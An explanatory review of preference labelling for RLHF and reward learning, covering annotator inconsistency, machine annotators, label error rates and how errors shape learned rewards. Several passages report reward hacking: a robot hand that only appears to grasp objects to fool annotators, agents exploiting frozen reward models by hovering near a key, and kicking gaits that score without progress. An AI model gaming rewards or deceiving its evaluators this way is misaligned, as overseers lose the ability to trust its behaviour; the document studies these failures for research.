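If labels are opinions, the methods of opinion research apply to them. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers work hard to combine annotators' preferences but rarely check whether the answers are preferences at all.

They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. The paper sorts annotators' answers into four types:

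| Type of answer | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | It changes when the question is repeated | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | It changes with the wording | Improve the question and treat the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task fails or people read it differently | Answers are illogical, or groups interpret the question differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
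| Genuine preference | It stays the same over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

Differences in interpretation are the hardest to detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. Written definitions only partly help, because people also interpret the definitions differently. The delivery-van experiments show the same problem with paths, where a person who judges by partial return and one who judges by regret can both be consistent and still disagree.

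If annotators disagree because they want different things, a developer might train a model that adapts to each user. If they want the same thing but interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people's scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the pairs of similar prompts, with an average gap of 34 points in those pairs. In PluriHarms, all 14 pairs showed such gaps, as did the answers of 91% of the annotators.

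These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from only fourteen pairs and from numerical scores, which people may find harder to give consistently than comparisons. The prompts were similar but not identical, so some of the gaps may have been justified.

The argument applies less directly to annotators who follow a rule. Someone comparing two Hoppers only needs to understand "further right" and doesn't need an opinion about hopping. But annotators can still misread the task or fail at it. The survey literature suggests offering a "don't know" option as a precaution, since adding one can dramatically change the distribution of answers. The 2017 annotators could answer "can't tell", but Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers had no such option.

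### Machine annotators and their prompts

A language model can replace human annotators, as in Constitutional AI. Its instructions are a prompt, so researchers can change one sentence and relabel the same pairs within hours. Human annotators, unlike a model, get tired, and researchers would need a new group of them for each version to keep the first version from influencing answers to the second.

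*TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating comparison data, measured agreement between annotators on 300 pairs of responses. Agreement between language models was consistently above 90%, well above the agreement between human annotators. In a few cases, a model did not follow the instructions and gave no usable answer.

High agreement among models does not show that their answers are right, because the models may share the same leanings. In the study of conflicting principles, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar priorities, mostly ranking support for democracy, respect for human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. The human annotators did not share this ranking, so using several models would not have corrected for the difference.

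### Changing only the written criteria

Pitis and his co-workers built a dataset in which the correct choice between two responses depends only on the written criterion. Each request comes with one pair of responses and two criteria, and the correct label reverses when the criterion changes. In one example, a user requests an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry.

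They tested reward models on these reversals and on four other datasets. Multifaceted Bench already included written context, and they added context to the other three. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the reference labels.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, no context | Mistral 7B, with context | Llama 3 70B, with context | Mistral 7B trained to use context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
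| Preference reversals | 51.0 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 98.5 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| HHH | 89.1 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| Reward Bench | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6 | 85.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

The 51% result follows from the design of the reversals, since no annotator could do better than chance on them without the criterion. The rise to 86.7% with the criterion shows that a reward model responds to a change in the written criterion. It still sometimes fails to use the criterion or misapplies it, but training on similar reversals removed most of these errors. Context made little difference on HHH and Reward Bench, where one response is usually better whichever criterion is applied.

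The reversals are an easy test, though. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the researchers deliberately avoided ambiguous cases, whereas real guidelines contain criteria that conflict or barely apply.

Pitis and colleagues also explain mathematically why stating the criterion should help. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses under the intended criterion c. Hats mark the model's estimates, and ĉ is the criterion that the model guesses. Then

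$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\le|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The model's total error is at most its error when given the right criterion plus the change in its estimate from guessing the wrong one. Suppose the flashlight explanation of the blue sky is better for a five-year-old by 2, so Δ, the value of the scientific explanation minus that of the flashlight one, is −2. When told that the reader is five, the model estimates −1.5. If it has to guess, it assumes that the reader wants science and estimates +1. The total error is then 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgement and 2.5 from the wrong guess, which writing down the criterion would prevent.

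There is less evidence of this kind from humans. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators judged separately which response was better, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and his co-workers found that the order of principles implied by the "better" judgments differed from the order for "more helpful" on 26% of pairs of principles, and from the order for "safer" on 32%. So the stated criterion changed which principles people favoured. People may have taken "better" to mean helpful more than safe, but the gap between the two percentages is small enough to be chance.

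### How much detail to write

More detailed instructions do not always produce a better model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared six prompts for a machine annotator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored responses from 0 to 9. For each prompt, they turned the scores into comparisons, trained the same language model on them, and tested the result on five benchmarks. They kept the requests and the number of pairs the same throughout.

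| Prompt | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| No training on comparisons | 34.03 |
| Score one response at a time | 43.45 |
| Score two responses together | 41.47 |
| Two together, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two together, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two together, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

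The simplest prompt beat the most detailed one by 3.1 points. He et al. conclude that simple prompts let the annotator use its own judgement, while a checklist restricts it. But showing two responses together instead of one lowered the score by 2.0 points, which is most of the gap. Adding general guidelines made almost no difference, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered the score by another 0.9 points. Differences this small may be partly noise.

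The experiment also did not test detailed guidelines for scoring a single response, so it does not show whether they would have made the best prompt worse. Language models wrote the detailed guidelines for each type of task, and a checklist from people who knew exactly what they wanted might have worked better.

These results are compatible with those on stated criteria because the two studies measured different things. Pitis and his co-workers tested whether labels matched a particular criterion, and a model can't match a criterion it doesn't know. The AIR study tested whether training on the labels improved performance on general benchmarks, which a capable annotator can probably judge without a checklist. Extra detail in the instructions is most likely to help when the developer wants something the annotator would not assume. For example, if an Enduro agent should drive level with other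 cars, a prompt to choose "the better driving" would probably produce the wrong labels, however capable the annotator was.

### Models that compare robot videos

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can also label robot behaviour. RL-VLM-F, an early system, used one to compare images of a robot. Newer systems evaluate whole videos. RoboReward, for example, scores a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5.

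Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, argue that scores alone are not enough. They had a larger model, GPT-5-mini, score robot videos and compare pairs of them. In about 20% of the training pairs, the model picked the video it had scored lower. Its comparisons matched the rankings of human experts better than its scores did.

The researchers therefore kept the comparisons and corrected the scores. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, but their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5. Before rounding, this is the smallest change, measured by squared differences, that removes the contradiction. The method works only when the comparisons contain no cycles. Cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of the groups, but no group had more than three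 videos, so few cycles were possible.

A four-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected data reached 78.0% on the researchers' own benchmark, almost the same as GPT-5-mini and about 10 points higher than a RoboReward model of the same size. Its scores and comparisons agreed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for RoboReward. In the other 28% of cases, its judgement still depended on whether the prompt asked for a score or a comparison.

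The preference for comparisons conflicts with the AIR result, where scoring one response at a time worked best. AIR judged the labels by benchmark scores after training on text, while the other study judged them by human rankings of videos, so neither result shows which format is better in general.

Wang and colleagues also worry that a model can give a correct progress score without understanding the scene, by relying on a feature that usually accompanies success. To counter this, they trained their model to judge answers to questions about the objects and actions in each video. The lack of depth in the video that misled the annotators of OpenAI's grasping robot could also mislead a machine annotator, and rewriting its prompt would not add the missing depth information.

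## How often and why labels are wrong

Researchers call a label wrong when it contradicts the true reward, the written instructions, another annotator's answer or the same annotator's earlier answer. These standards can conflict. For example, an annotator might choose a Walker that walks steadily for 1.2 m over one that covers 1.5 m but is about to fall when its clip ends.

| Standard | Is the label wrong? |
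|---|---|
| True reward | Yes, because it mainly rewards forward speed and neither robot has fallen yet |
| 2017 instructions | Yes, because movement to the right comes first and annotators should ignore what happens after the clip |
| Yuan and colleagues' instructions | No, because normal walking comes before distance |
| Another annotator | Only if that person chose the other robot, perhaps without noticing the lean |
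| Same annotator, earlier | Only if the annotator has changed their mind |

An error rate means little unless we know what standard the labels were judged against. Measuring how consistent annotators are, or how often they agree with each other, does not reveal errors they repeat or share, such as always overlooking collisions.

### Slips and close calls

Some labels are wrong because the annotator clicked the wrong button or looked away at a key moment. In Knox and colleagues' delivery-van study, 35 people at least once marked hitting a sheep as preferable, most of them probably by mistake.

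Researchers can estimate how common slips are by asking the same question twice. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had 21 people compare 105 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. Ten of the pairs came up a second time, and people gave the same answer 79% of the time. If every answer has the same chance e of being a slip, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

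$$2e(1-e)=0.21$$

This gives a slip rate of about 12%, higher than the minimum error rate of 5% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The estimate is rough because it ignores ties and because people probably slip more often on difficult pairs.

Other wrong labels come from clips that are almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the worse clip 27% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by 1, and 47.5% of the time if they differ by 0.1. Each of these errors does little harm because the clips are so close, but together they raise the measured error rate. A project that selects uncertain pairs may therefore record more errors than one that selects pairs at random, even if its annotators are just as careful.

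### What a video does not show

If the true reward penalises large torques and two Hoppers move equally well, their clips' rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the annotator has to guess which is higher. Christiano and colleagues avoided such errors by removing the penalty.

Lyu and colleagues asked the 21 people which features of the robot arm's movement they had overlooked. Eighteen had not considered power use and 14 had not considered contact force, neither of which is visible in a video. Eight had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can, which is visible. Nobody had overlooked collisions altogether, though one of 12 other people interviewed earlier had missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Some interviewees said they would consider force and power use if they had the information.

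A misleading camera view can be worse than missing information, because it can make bad behaviour look good. OpenAI's robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects is an example. OpenAI does not describe how the behaviour developed, but it probably went like this:

1. By accident, the hand passes in front of the object in a few clips, and annotators prefer these clips because the hand seems to be holding it.
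2. The reward model learns to give this position a high score.
3. The policy moves the hand there more often, so more clips show the illusion and more labels reward it.

Slips affect labels for good and bad behaviour alike, but here training pushes the agent towards whatever fools the annotators. Hiring more annotators would not have helped, because they would have seen the same flat picture and agreed with one another. The thick white lines worked because they helped annotators judge depth. OpenAI does not report how many labels were wrong before or after it added the lines.

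### Criteria that change during the work

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 participants, who each compared 36 pairs without being given a ranked list of criteria, then watched a recording of their own session and explained how they had decided. All of them put either safety or efficiency first, but many had trouble settling on the details.

One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he thought the robot would be unable to pick it up. Then he saw the robot push a can over and grab it, and he changed his priorities. His early and late labels reflected different priorities, so they could contradict each other even if he made no mistakes. Other participants could not tell whether a path was long or short because they had not yet seen enough paths to compare it with.

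A written priority rule would remove some of this drift but not all, because an annotator judging whether two robots are "roughly tied" still needs a sense of how much robots usually differ, and that sense can change during the session.

### Helping annotators notice more

Lyu and colleagues built a labelling tool, also called FARPLS, to address these difficulties. It has four main aids:

- **Order of pairs.** The tool starts with videos that differ clearly from one another, so that people quickly see the range of behaviour. Similar videos come later.
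- **Key moments.** Buttons jump to events such as a collision or the moment the robot releases the can. The preview of each event uses the camera angle that shows it best.
- **Charts.** For each video, a chart shows the feature on which it is most unusual, such as path length or contact force, and how it compares with the other videos.
- **Repeated pairs.** After each batch of about ten pairs, the tool repeats an earlier one. It then praises the annotator for a consistent answer or suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

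A second group of 21 people used the tool and gave the same answer to repeated pairs 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the group without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). By the earlier formula, the slip rate was about 6% with the tool and about 12% without it. People who used the tool also found it easier to form criteria and were less bored.

Annotators with the aids were not significantly more confident than those without (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8). Those without were fairly sure of their labels despite being less consistent, so a project should not rely on annotators' confidence to judge label quality.

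The aids also slowed people down. Average labelling time rose from about 23 minutes to 31, an increase of 39%. A slip rate of e shrinks the difference between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed grows roughly with

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Cutting slips from 12% to 6% would therefore reduce the number of labels needed by about a quarter, but each label would take 39% longer, so the total time would stay about the same. If random slips were the only problem, a project could do just as well by collecting more labels without the aids. The aids are more valuable if they also correct errors that people repeat, such as ignoring contact force.

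The experiment does not show whether they do. People may have been more consistent partly because they relied on the same chart both times. This group also learned from the messages how consistent they had been, which may have encouraged them to repeat earlier answers. People received all the aids at once, so it is unclear which helped. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so we also don't know whether a robot would learn better from them.

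### Fatigue and strain

Several of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed found the work boring or mentally exhausting, and one called it "incredibly tedious". The interviews don't show how much this worsened their labels. Researchers could check whether people become less consistent towards the end of a session, but Lyu and colleagues compared the groups only by each person's overall consistency.

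Annotators who compare chatbot responses may read about abuse, violence or suicide for hours, under pressure to work quickly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain could make them favour responses that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally over responses that also offer advice or suggest professional help.

More labels would not average out such a shift. Let p₀ be the normal probability that annotators prefer the comforting response, f the share of labels made under strain, and d the amount by which strain raises that probability. The average becomes

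$$\bar p=p_0+f\,d$$

If strain affects 20% of labels and makes labelers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response in those cases, the overall rate at which they choose it rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that response then gains about 0.12 in learned reward. The gain is small, but it could recur in every conversation about distress.

Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. It also means that checking whether colleagues agree would not reveal the problem.

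All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but do not measure an effect. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate or classify harmful content, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

The audit would give chatbots 200 requests, half of them about trauma or loneliness, and measure features such as how early a response affirms the user's feelings. The researchers plan to try it first on three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. This pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it could not show that annotators' strain caused a chatbot's style. The new preference labels for one of those stages came from GPT-4o, not people.

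Testing this directly would require either records of what each annotator had read and for how long, which usually only the companies have, or an experiment that assigned people to different working conditions. For clips, fatigue is a more relevant concern than distress, because the simulated robots in this research are unlikely to upset anyone.

### Agreement with experts

In one of their driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues measured how closely crowd workers' labels matched their own. The researchers first labelled 300 clips of a self-driving car making a left turn. Five crowd workers labelled 100 clips each under three conditions. In the first, they had only the task description, and in the second they also had five worked examples. In the third, the researchers added a filter that checked some answers against expert labels and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. Agreement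 rose with each condition and reached 98% in the third.

That figure describes the labels left after the filter removed the worst ones, so it is not the accuracy of a typical crowd worker. It also covers only one of the 30 tasks. The experts wrote the instructions, so the result mainly shows that, with examples and checks, people can apply instructions almost exactly as their writers intended.

Agents may learn more from labels that follow the instructions than from labels that follow the true reward. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on recordings of the same left turn. Those trained on crowd labels succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 52% for agents trained on synthetic labels and 53% for agents trained on the true reward, which combined eight factors. Crowd labels gave no advantage when the car had to avoid a vehicle cutting in, where the success rates were 80%, 81% and 85%, in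 that order. Each result is an average of only three runs.

### Labels that contradict the reward more often than chance

Yang and colleagues used a different standard, the true reward, and found much higher error rates. They examined human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for Preference Transformer. The labels covered two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, and in both the hand has to turn a pen to match a target angle. Yang and colleagues call the labels "exceptionally noisy" because they contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

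Carelessness alone can't easily explain these rates. An annotator who guessed at random on every pair would contradict the reward about half the time, and one who tried to follow the reward but sometimes slipped or guessed would do so less often. Annotators who are wrong more than half the time must be responding to something in the clips that tends to go with a lower reward.

The annotators may have judged progress. Suppose the reward at each step is the pen's alignment with the target, from 0 to 1. In one clip, the alignment improves from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 2.0. In the other, it stays at 0.7, for a total of 2.8. The second clip has the higher reward, but someone who values progress will choose the first. Clips that start badly have the most room for progress, so this criterion could contradict the reward in most pairs.

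Some labels could also be wrong because the reward depends on a quantity that annotators cannot see. By itself, this would only make their answers random with respect to the reward, so about 50% of labels would be wrong. The error rate would rise above 50% if the clips that looked better tended to do worse on the hidden quantity.

Labels could also contradict the reward more than half the time by chance or because of how ties are counted. If each label were a coin toss, about 3% of datasets with 100 labels would have a contradiction rate of at least 60%, and about 18% would have a rate of at least 55%. With 1,000 labels, even 55% would be very unlikely. If a "tie" counts as a contradiction whenever the clips' true total rewards differ, an annotator who chooses at random among left, right and tie will be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

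To see how such errors affect learning, Yang and colleagues reversed synthetic labels at random on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. With 20% of the labels reversed, their method still beat every earlier offline method they tested. As the rate approached 50%, all the methods performed worse, and their method's advantage shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their results with the pen.

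The test shows only what happens when labelling errors are random. Randomly reversing a fraction e of the labels multiplies their signal by 1 − 2e, which leaves 60% of it at an error rate of 20% and none at 50%. At 60%, the factor is −0.2, so the labels would train the agent to prefer worse behaviour. Labels from people who apply a different criterion can have the same error rate and still be useful for training.

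The agents' scores with the pen also suggest that most of the labels were not mistakes. Yang and colleagues' agents scored 70 on the dataset with the 60% rate and 89 on the other, where 100 is expert performance. But the agents may have learned much of this skill from the recordings. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues avoided the wider benchmark collection that includes these datasets because offline agents can do well there even with wrong rewards, a problem called "survival instinct".

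Yuan and colleagues collected their own crowd labels for the same two pen tasks. With the same learning algorithm and the simplest reward model, agents trained on crowd labels scored 57 and 63, while those trained on synthetic labels scored 50 and 60. The crowd labels were therefore no worse than the synthetic ones in that experiment, though the survival instinct may have hidden a difference. Kim and colleagues had found that expert labels often differed from synthetic ones. Yuan and colleagues interpret this disagreement differently, as a sign that the synthetic labels may be misleading.

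Repeating some of the pen comparisons would help to show why the annotators' labels contradicted the reward. If the annotators changed many of their answers, they were probably guessing. If they gave the same answers, they were probably following a criterion of their own, and researchers could ask them what it was.

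## What label errors do to the policy

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can produce very different agents. Random errors mostly weaken what the reward model learns, but errors that correlate with a feature of the clips teach it a different goal. Training can then turn a rare mistake into the agent's main behaviour.

### Random flips

Suppose that an annotator prefers clip 1 with probability P, but every answer has a chance e of ending up reversed. The stored label favours clip 1 if the annotator chose it and no reversal happened, or if the annotator chose clip 2 and a reversal happened:

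$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, a preference probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the preference probability, so the fitted difference falls from 2.94 to 1.82.

| True difference in score | Fitted, 10% flipped | Fitted, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
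| 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The better clip still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, but large score differences shrink much more than small ones. With 10% of labels flipped, a small difference keeps about 80% of its size, while no difference can exceed 2.20, because even the most obvious pair gets the right label only 90% of the time.

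Label errors distort trade-offs when they shrink some reward differences more than others. If all differences shrank by the same factor, the best policy would stay the same, at least in episodes of fixed length. Suppose a fast Hopper stride is worth 1 point more than a slow one, and a fall costs 5 points. Some comparisons show a fast stride against a slow one, and others show a fall against no fall, but the clips are too short to show both several strides and a fall. With 10% of labels flipped, the model learns that a fast stride is worth only 0.78 points more than a slow one and that a fall costs 2.14.

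A reckless gait might gain four fast strides for every fall. Its true value is 4 − 5 = −1, so a careful gait is better. Its learned value is 3.1 − 2.1, or about +1, so the agent learns to be reckless. The reward model causes this mistake even though it ranks both kinds of pairs correctly.

If researchers know the flip rate, they can apply the formula to the model's predictions, which brings the fitted difference back to 2.94. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random is equivalent to using the formula with e = 0.05. If the real flip rate is 10%, that assumption recovers a difference of only 2.20.

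*B-Pref* reports marginal gains from a related correction on a simulated Walker with 500 labels and a 10% error rate. However, its researchers applied the formula to the labels instead of the predictions, so an answer of "left" counted as 95% left. This shrinks the fitted difference further, from 1.82 to 1.54 in the example, so the result is weak evidence about the 2017 correction.

### Errors that follow a pattern

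Suppose that annotators overrate one feature of the clips. They then answer as if the reward at each step were r + b, where r is the intended reward and b is the amount by which they overrate what they see. As labels accumulate, the reward model approaches r + b, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t b_t\Big]$$

More labels reduce random error in the estimate but leave b unchanged, and they can make the outcome worse. Suppose a Hopper can learn gait A, truly worth 10, or gait B, truly worth 8, and annotators overrate B by 3 because it looks smoother. The estimates then centre on 10 for A and 11 for B. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 with 700 labels, A still gets the higher estimate by chance about 36% of the time. With 70,000 labels, the standard deviation falls to 0.2, and A gets the higher estimate about once in 5,000 attempts.

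The error rate may not reveal the problem early on, because the labels can look almost perfect when gait B appears in only 2% of the clips. Once the agent starts to use that gait, most of the new clips show it.

### Why training magnifies errors

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward. Some of that behaviour is good, and some of it scores well only because the reward model overrates it.

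Suppose an agent can choose among 100 behaviours. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow the same distribution independently. The behaviour with the highest prediction will have a predicted value of about 3.5 on average but a true value of about 1.8, while the truly best behaviour is worth about 2.5. With 10,000 behaviours, the top-predicted behaviour's predicted value rises to about 5.4 and its true value to about 2.7. The errors average zero over all behaviours in both cases, but a wider search leads to a larger overestimate.

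An agent can also keep returning to the same overrated situation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exact everywhere except in one situation, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If that situation makes up 0.1% of the labelled steps, the model's average error is 0.001. A policy that stays there gets the highest possible predicted reward and no true reward. In general, if the average error is ε and a situation makes up a share D of the data, the error in that situation can be as large as ε/D.

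Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, as they usually do with chatbots.

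A reward model can also predict labels well by relying on the wrong feature. In most clips, a Hopper that travels further also moves its leg faster. A model that rewards leg speed will match nearly all the labels, including those held out for testing. An agent trained on it could earn high reward by lying on its back and kicking, without travelling at all.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) studied such failures in several simulated tasks. Some reward models had very low error on test comparisons but produced poor policies. Irrelevant features, wrong labels and information missing from the model's input all made the problem worse. Wrong labels matter here because few comparisons may separate the real cause from a feature that usually occurs with it. If only 14 of 700 labels compare a clip of a fast-moving leg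 with a clip of a longer hop, and 30% of labels are wrong, about four of those 14 will favour the leg.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

In the 2017 Atari experiments, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes: annotators made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run differently, and labels arrived unevenly, so too many covered one narrow phase of training. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

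A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% in similar work. By the earlier formula for how mistakes raise the number of labels needed, 5,500 labels with a random error rate of 10% are as useful as about 3,500 correct ones, or about 4,500 if the rate is 5%. Mistakes could therefore account for much of the gap if they were random and at the upper end of that range.

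Losing information may be especially harmful in Qbert, where the human-trained agent never beat the first level. Ibarz and colleagues report that the 2017 method scored about 13,000 with 5,500 labels and 5,000 with 3,300. Christiano and colleagues blamed confusing clips, which may have made the loss of information larger. Ibarz and colleagues also found that human labels for Qbert missed fine distinctions, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, though, the reward learned from people followed the score well.

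### Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The human annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. As in 2017, the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in a clip.

Human labels led to better results than synthetic labels only in BeamRider. They led to similar results in most other games, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each human result came from a single run, compared with three for each synthetic result.

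The researchers suggest that human labels might do worse because people make mistakes or because they follow a goal that differs from the game's score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators' goal clearly differed from the game's score. They penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. Standing still helps avoid death but earns no points. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball because the restart offered an easy hit.

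Whether these labels were errors depends on whether we judge them by the annotators' instructions or by progress in the game. The 2017 Atari instructions told annotators to count a death as "definitely bad". If Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same rule, the contractors may have applied it correctly, and the problem may have been that the rule didn't suit a game where progress requires risk.

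The annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, although judging only the visible outcome should have ruled this out. In Enduro, rewarding progress had helped the 2017 agent, but here it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. If a reward model rewards walking towards a door, for example, an agent can collect that reward repeatedly by turning back and approaching again. Rewarding partial progress is safe only if the agent cannot get more reward by repeating it than by finishing the task.

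Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels to measure the effect of mistakes alone. At the 5% to 10% rates they had observed in people, the errors had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Points are so rare in the game that in most pairs, neither clip shows any being scored. Suppose only 5% of 6,800 pairs, or 340, contain useful information about the score. If annotators wrongly prefer one clip in 5% to 10% of the other pairs, they add between 323 and 646 meaningless preferences. These could outnumber the useful labels, even though at least 90% of all labels are correct.

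### Agents trained on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody corrects a reward model. For each game, they stopped updating the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. A finished reward model should make learning easier, since the agent does not start with a poor one.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

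These reward models almost certainly came from synthetic labels, since only experiments with synthetic labels had several runs to choose from, so the failures probably didn't require labelling mistakes. The researchers found that the models matched the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit the imprecise timing. For example, a model might give the reward slightly too early, when the player is about to pick up a key. An agent could then hover next to the key without ever taking it.

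During normal training, an annotator would soon see clips of this hovering and prefer others. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. During normal training, the score dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The endless volleys in Pong were a related failure, but in that case labeling had stopped after the first stage of training.

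Correct labels collected throughout training could also fail to teach the right trade-off. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air, but none of the agents learned to do so. The penalty for ending a game was small compared with the reward for shooting more enemies underwater. The comparisons also didn't capture how much more the agent could earn by rescuing a full set of divers.

### Simulated annotators with different faults

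Injecting errors lets researchers study one fault at a time. *B-Pref* does this with six simulated annotators, which all use a common formula. For a clip of H steps, the weighted total is

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

Here r is the true reward, and γ controls how much weight earlier steps receive. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the consistency number β, gives the probability P of preferring clip 1 from the two clips' weighted totals.

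| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the larger true total |
| Stoc | Chooses with probability P, using β = 1 and γ = 1 |
| Mistake | Like Oracle, but reverses 10% of answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Answers "tie" if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Always chooses the larger weighted total, using γ = 0.9 |

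In a clip of 50 steps, the Myopic annotator gives the first step 0.6% of the weight of the last one. The threshold for Skip and Equal is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip, so it rises as the agent improves.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both methods worked fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. The results with Stoc were poor because its answers carry less information. A mismatch between the annotator and the formula cannot explain them, since Stoc answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

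On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle did. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips apparently taught the reward model distinctions that did not matter. This supports letting annotators answer "tie" or decline to answer. But unlike people, the simulated annotators always knew exactly how close two clips were.

### Errors that depend on the clips

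A 10% chance of reversing any label treats an obvious fall and a barely visible stumble alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constant error rate with a function N of the two clips:

$$P'=P(1-N)+(1-P)N$$

If N is constant, this is the formula for random flips. The researchers tried functions that made errors more likely when two clips were similar, when the torques in the two clips differed, or when the current reward model was unsure which clip was better. They also combined these conditions.

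They tested them mainly on RIME, a method that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024 to handle random errors. As Li and colleagues describe it, RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that are close to the prediction and reverses some that are far from it. For example, if the model gives the left clip a 90% chance of being preferred, a "left" label has a loss of 0.11 and a "right" label has a loss of 2.30, so the "right" label looks suspicious.

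The table shows RIME's average final returns over five runs, with 30% of labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
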